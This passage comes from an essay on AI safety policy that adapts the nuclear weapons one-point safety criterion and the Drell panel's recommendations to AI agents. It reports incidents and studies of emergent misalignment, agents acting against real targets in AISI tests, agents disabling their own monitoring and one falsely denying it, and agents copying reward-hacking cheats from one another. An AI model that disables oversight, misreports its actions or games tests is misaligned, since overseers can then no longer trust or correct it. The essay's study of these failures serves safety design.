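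Nobody has settled why the effects of narrow training spread in this way. One explanation is that a model learns many personas during pre-training, and that bad examples strengthen a villainous one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the relevant internal features to web documents with recurring stories of villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that suppressing one set of internal patterns throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried changing the training schedule instead, but found no schedule that clearly prevented the broad effects while the model learned the narrow task equally well. If the persona explanation is right, it supports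 Aydin and colleagues' view that pre-training is the place to intervene, though it doesn't show that their method would work.

After researchers trained them on thousands of bad examples, these models sometimes gave alarming answers to questions, but none caused a catastrophe. The experiments show that a developer cannot assume a fault in one part of the training will affect only the related behaviour. A payment agent fine-tuned on careless bookkeeping might become untrustworthy in ways unrelated to bookkeeping. The $10,000 account would still limit its spending unless the agent deliberately found a way around the limit.

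### Inherent safety or separation

The separate account does not quite meet the second half of Walske's criterion, because it keeps the money away from the agent but leaves the agent as dangerous as before. The weapons equivalent is the older method of storing the nuclear material apart from the explosive.

The Drell panel questioned the inherent-safety requirement because a weapon might be safer if its plutonium were kept physically apart from insensitive high explosive until arming. The panel thought this approach might be worth returning to, and that the safety gain could well matter more than any added weight or lost reliability. It did not know whether such designs would prove practical, and wanted the laboratories to study them aggressively.

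This is a serious objection to copying the 1968 rule word for word. An inherently one-point-safe weapon still contains everything it needs for a full nuclear explosion, while a weapon whose plutonium is kept elsewhere does not, whatever happens to its explosive. The AI equivalent is to withhold access or capabilities, for example by giving a customer-service agent no way to run code. Withholding is also easier to verify than good character. An auditor can look up an account balance or a list of permissions, but no comparable inspection shows that a model's training has gone well.

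Separation can fail unnoticed, however, just as a safing device can. A manager might raise a spending limit for one busy week and forget to lower it. The second part of the rewritten criterion should therefore probably allow separation only if no single fault can undo it. The nightly refill would fail that test, as would an agent that could approve its own requests for access.

### The price of safety and the burden of proof

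Separation and safer materials have drawbacks, which the Drell panel described for the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile. In 1983 the government chose conventional high explosive for the W88. Insensitive high explosive releases less energy for its weight, so it would have made each warhead heavier. To keep its full range, the missile would have had to carry warheads with a modestly lower yield, or seven warheads instead of eight. Keeping all eight at full yield would have reduced the range by perhaps 10 per cent. Officials thought the safety benefit insignificant because the missiles were so isolated during handling.

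The warheads also sat around the missile's third-stage motor, which used a propellant that could detonate. A safer propellant in that stage would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 per cent. By 1990 the panel was less confident than officials had been in 1983 that a handling accident would not scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear yield, and it called for an immediate review. The trade-off had also changed, since a safer missile might fly even farther than the existing one if arms treaties reduced the number of warheads it carried. Crews could also lower the risk without any redesign by attaching the warheads after loading the missile into the submarine.

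Experts repeatedly raised concerns from 1974 onward about the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile carried by bombers. They feared that a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber, might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. The missile stayed on alert bombers until June 1990, when the Defense Secretary removed it after the concerns became public. The Drell panel did not think this was enough, because the missiles remained in reserve and crews might have to load them again in a crisis, under the most stressful conditions. An AI developer that suspends an agent's risky permissions but restores them whenever a deadline is close would be making the same mistake.

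These cases suggest setting an agent's limits before customers depend on it, since later changes compete with new products for money and attention. The stockpile improvement programme gave priority to producing new weapons, and by about 1990 only slightly more than half the stockpile had the modern strong and weak links that engineers had developed eighteen years earlier. The W88 figures are also a good model for reporting the capability lost to a limit. A developer could report which tasks an agent can no longer do under a given limit, such as paying the largest 5 per cent of invoices, and let managers decide whether the limit is worth it.

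The panel's rule was that when people disagree about whether a system is safe, "the burden of proof must be placed on proving the system to be safe". A lack of evidence that it was unsafe was not enough. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same rule for AI developers above some threshold of risk or capability. Under that rule, a record of a thousand payments without an error would not be a reason to give the payment agent the main account.

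The Drell panel also wanted "red teams" to challenge each weapon's design and handling. No member could belong to the team developing the weapon, and unresolved disputes could go up to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. Los Alamos and Livermore would each lead the review of the other's designs. The existing review groups were less independent, because the armed service that would use the weapon always chaired them and most members usually reported to it. An AI company has much the same arrangement if its safety reviewers report to the head of the product they review.

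The burden of proof can require a developer to show reviewers what the agent is able to reach and what would happen if it used that access in the worst possible way. A developer who can't show this has a good reason to give the agent less access. Demonstrating a probability of one in a million is not a workable requirement, because the panel itself considered such a figure impossible to confirm for every contingency.

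## The case against the model, and the evidence on each dispute

Critics of nuclear comparisons in AI policy usually object that the two technologies are too different. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in four areas: the early control of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Weapon design is not among them, so much of the standard criticism has little to do with one-point safety. For example, Klyman and Piliero (2024) think in *AI and the A-bomb* that the differences outweigh the similarities because so many companies build AI, no clear line separates peaceful systems from harmful ones, and a released model is almost impossible to contain. These are good reasons to doubt that governments could stop AI from spreading, but they have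 little bearing on whether an engineer can limit the damage from a fault.

Fine-tuning can easily remove an AI model's guardrails, which weakens the analogy with one-point safety. A weapon that is one-point safe by design stays that way unless somebody rebuilds it, but anyone who can retrain an AI model may be able to train its safety away.

Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can provide concepts, highlight past mistakes or make bold proposals easier to discuss, and people can learn even from a nuclear policy that would clearly fail for AI. This is a fair defence of studying the weapons rule, but copying the rule needs a stronger argument, because a design rule has to work in practice.

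### A harm limit without a physical quantity

One objection is that AI has no counterpart to nuclear yield and no physical model of the hazard, so a developer can't specify the class of faults or the limit on harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the best grounds for this objection in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, which draws on their experience with critical systems such as aircraft flight control. They point out that hazards lie in a system's surroundings. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed surroundings. Its developer doesn't know whether a customer will use it to draft letters or run a chemical plant, and so can't properly analyse the hazards.

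Nuclear engineers deal with the endless variety of possible accidents by designing for the worst credible events, such as the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone could easily list enough such events for AI. They add that showing a system meets its specification usually requires knowing how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Developers instead test the system from the outside, which gives "very low confidence", whereas the weapons designers of 1959 had a model of a one-point detonation, though a poor one.

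No public body has settled on a numerical limit for acceptable risk from AI, either. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recall that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the everyday risk that people already accept. They object that AI companies are choosing their own limits, and they argue that a system's safety can be judged only for a specific use.

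This objection defeats any attempt to call a model "one-point safe" in general, but it is much weaker against a rule for a particular deployment. The payment agent's $10,000 limit was based on what the company could afford to lose, and a bank balance is at least as easy to measure as a yield. Bloomfield and Rushby cite civil aviation's rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. That rule doesn't depend on a single physical measure of catastrophe, so it is probably a closer precedent for AI than the weapons rule.

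Aviation also shows where such a rule tends to fail. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MCAS crashes, the designers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft failures to mistakes in the system's requirements, and none to a failure in checking that the system met them. AI developers should therefore expect to make more mistakes in listing faults and harms than in enforcing the limits.

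For systems that nobody fully understands, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend defining a region of safe operation and enforcing it with a simple, separate monitor, which they call a guard. Reactor operators, for example, can judge a reactor's state from a few temperatures, pressures and flows. An argument that needs no probabilities is better still. A civil reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider this much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. Keeping the main account out of an agent's reach supports the same kind of argument.

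Developers could settle much of this dispute by keeping a public record. Before each deployment, they would declare which harms the agent could cause and how large, then compare every later incident with the declaration. If losses stayed within the declared limits for several years and across many kinds of work, the lack of a counterpart to nuclear yield would hardly matter. If agents kept causing harm in ways that nobody had listed, the objection would be right. Developers would also have to add up small losses, since Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks can become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale.

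### Accidents and adversaries

One-point safety is a rule about accidents, but a capable AI agent may act against its own safeguards, a risk that stopped being hypothetical in 2026.

In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing how well agents could attack simulated computer networks. It had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs out of 122 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm. It cautions that errors in the set-up had led agents in some runs to believe they could not solve the task within its rules, and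 that it cannot be certain when the agent understood that its targets were real.

In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine coding work weakened the systems that monitored them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken it. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. Anthropic investigated incidents involving its own Claude models and attributed them to recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task and a tendency to disregard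 evidence that the model was on the real internet.

For a limit on harm, the difference between an accident and an adversary matters less than it seems, because the weapons criterion already assumes that detonation starts at the worst point, whether chance or an agent selects it. But an adversary, unlike a fire, can try again after failing, combine several weaknesses or tamper with the limit itself. A developer can allow for repeated and combined attempts by treating everything one agent does as a single fault. Protecting the limit itself is harder, because the agent must have no means of changing it.

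The evidence on that last point is mixed. In OpenAI's October cases, the monitoring was clearly within the agents' reach. In AISI's test, the agents used internet access the testers had given them, and none tried to break out of the sealed environment around AISI's other systems. Neither episode shows an agent defeating a firm limit. But earlier in the year, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, so developers can't assume that a barrier they intend to be firm will hold.

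AISI concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", and that evaluators should limit the scope of any misbehaviour in advance. AISI was not writing about weapons, but its conclusion is very close to the second half of Walske's criterion. It suggests that a capable, uncooperative agent is a reason for inherent limits rather than an argument against them.

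OpenAI says it is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. A good test would separately vary whether disabling the monitor helps the agent finish its task and whether the agent has done anything the monitor would catch. An agent that disables the monitor only when this helps with the task is overzealous, and a developer can treat its behaviour as an ordinary fault. If an agent disables the monitor more often when it has something to hide, it is an adversary, and the developer should expect it to attack the other limits as well.

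### Failures that arrive together

A rule about single faults may miss how disasters usually happen. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this argument to US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many close calls behind an apparently good record. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson goes further, arguing that an accident can happen while every component works as specified, because the danger lies in how the components interact.

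Weapons engineers accept much of this. In *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, Donnell (2011) writes that one accident may involve fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity, and that designers should assume these happen together or in the worst possible order. Even so, the United States had not developed a design requirement for accidental detonations that start at several points. Designers had to evaluate the possibility and consequences of such detonations but had no numerical limit to meet.

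Copies of one AI model share its faults and may also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

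In one experiment, agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. In later rounds, 94 per cent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Two agents that each cheated independently 33 per cent of the time would both cheat in about 11 per cent of cases, but this rises to about 31 per cent if the second agent sees the first one's cheat accepted and then cheats 94 per cent of the time. Anyone who relied on the second agent as an independent check on the first would therefore greatly underestimate the chance that both cheat.

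Catching cheating did not stop it from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. AISI saw something similar that it had not set up, when one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that agents in later runs found and used.

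Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them, and on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, the influence of an earlier cheat largely disappeared. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may be quite different in other work.

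The best reply to this objection is that the criterion's four-pound limit applies to everything that follows from a detonation at one point, including any chain reaction. Similarly, an AI developer would count a whole outbreak of copied cheating as the consequence of the first cheat and apply the harm limit to the total, as with the fifty payment agents. A single-fault rule can therefore cover failures that spread, but not unrelated failures that coincide or Leveson's accidents in which nothing has failed.

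Accident investigators could estimate how much this leaves out by tracing a large number of serious AI incidents to their origins and counting how many began with one fault that spread and how many needed two or more unrelated faults. If a large majority were of the second kind, the rule would be addressing the less important problem. Repeating Vaid's experiments with teams built from several different models would show how much of the spread depends on agents having the same faults.

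### Several layers or one limit

The remaining objection is that layers of safeguards are a better model than any single property of a design. Its supporters often cite an accident on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One broke apart on impact, and the other came down by parachute with little damage. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer quoted in Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, later wrote that the parachuted bomb had four safety mechanisms and that the accident had damaged or activated three of them. One low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from the explosive. Jones also knew of flights on which shorted wires or human error had put such a switch in the wrong position.

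Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, use Goldsboro to argue for defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. They think it suits technologies that are complex, face uncertain threats and could do great harm if they fail, and AI fits all three. They want developers to adopt several independent measures for each important safety activity, from company governance to monitoring after release.

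Goldsboro partly supports them, because the danger there was a normal firing signal, which one-point safety does not protect against. But the accident also shows that counting layers can overstate how much protection they give. If three independent safeguards each failed in one accident in a thousand, all three would fail together in one accident in a billion. At Goldsboro three failed in a single crash, partly because an accidental drop produces much the same conditions as a deliberate one.

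Engineers developed strong links and weak links to prevent accidental detonation. The strong link is a mechanical switch that closes only when it receives a complicated pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to imitate. The weapon does not contain the pattern until the crew deliberately arms it, and a wrong pattern locks the switch permanently. No switch can survive every fire, so the weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, and that heat destroys well before the strong link is damaged.

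Weaver explains that engineers can seldom build and test one device to a standard of one in a million, so they combine several. Two safety subsystems that each fail once in a thousand accidents will both fail once in a million, but only if their failures are independent. Weaver says this independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex.

A small calculation shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose that each link fails with probability *q* and that a share *β* of those failures have a common cause that defeats both links. The chance that both fail is then *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)². With *q* at one in a thousand, it comes to:

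| Share of link failures with a common cause | Chance that both links fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 per cent | 2 in a million |
| 1 per cent | 11 in a million |
| 10 per cent | 101 in a million |

These shares are illustrative and were not published by the weapons laboratories. At 1 per cent, common causes account for ten of the eleven failures in a million. A third link with the same weakness would reduce the total only to ten. A share of 1 per cent seems optimistic when one AI model checks another, especially if both come from the same developer and learned from much the same data.

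Bloomfield and Rushby judge software similarly. They have little doubt that adding a second, independently developed component makes a system safer, but the improvement is hard to quantify, so confidence in the system increases less than its safety does. For weapons, Donnell addresses this problem by requiring at least three independent safety subsystems and basing each weak link on a simple physical property, such as a melting point. AI systems have few properties that are as dependable.

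Weapons designers use both layers of defence and an inherent limit, although supporters of defence in depth sometimes write as if a developer had to choose between them. Weaver notes that US weapons have to meet Walske's limits on malfunctions, which the links help them do, and also his one-point criterion. The links offer no protection if a crash sets off the explosive directly.

The links also have parallels in AI design, although the weapons engineers did not make the comparison. Barring an agent from approving its own access is like keeping the arming pattern out of the weapon. A developer could also build a kind of weak link by making the agent's access expire as soon as its monitor stops reporting. In OpenAI's October cases, an agent that removed its monitoring would then have lost the ability to continue.

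Developers can measure whether layers of safeguards alone would be enough. They could feed a very large number of simulated faults to a system with two safeguards, collect a thousand that got past the first, and count how many also got past the second. If each safeguard misses one fault in a thousand and the two are independent, about one of the thousand should get past the second. If 1 per cent of the failures have a common cause that defeats both safeguards, about eleven should.
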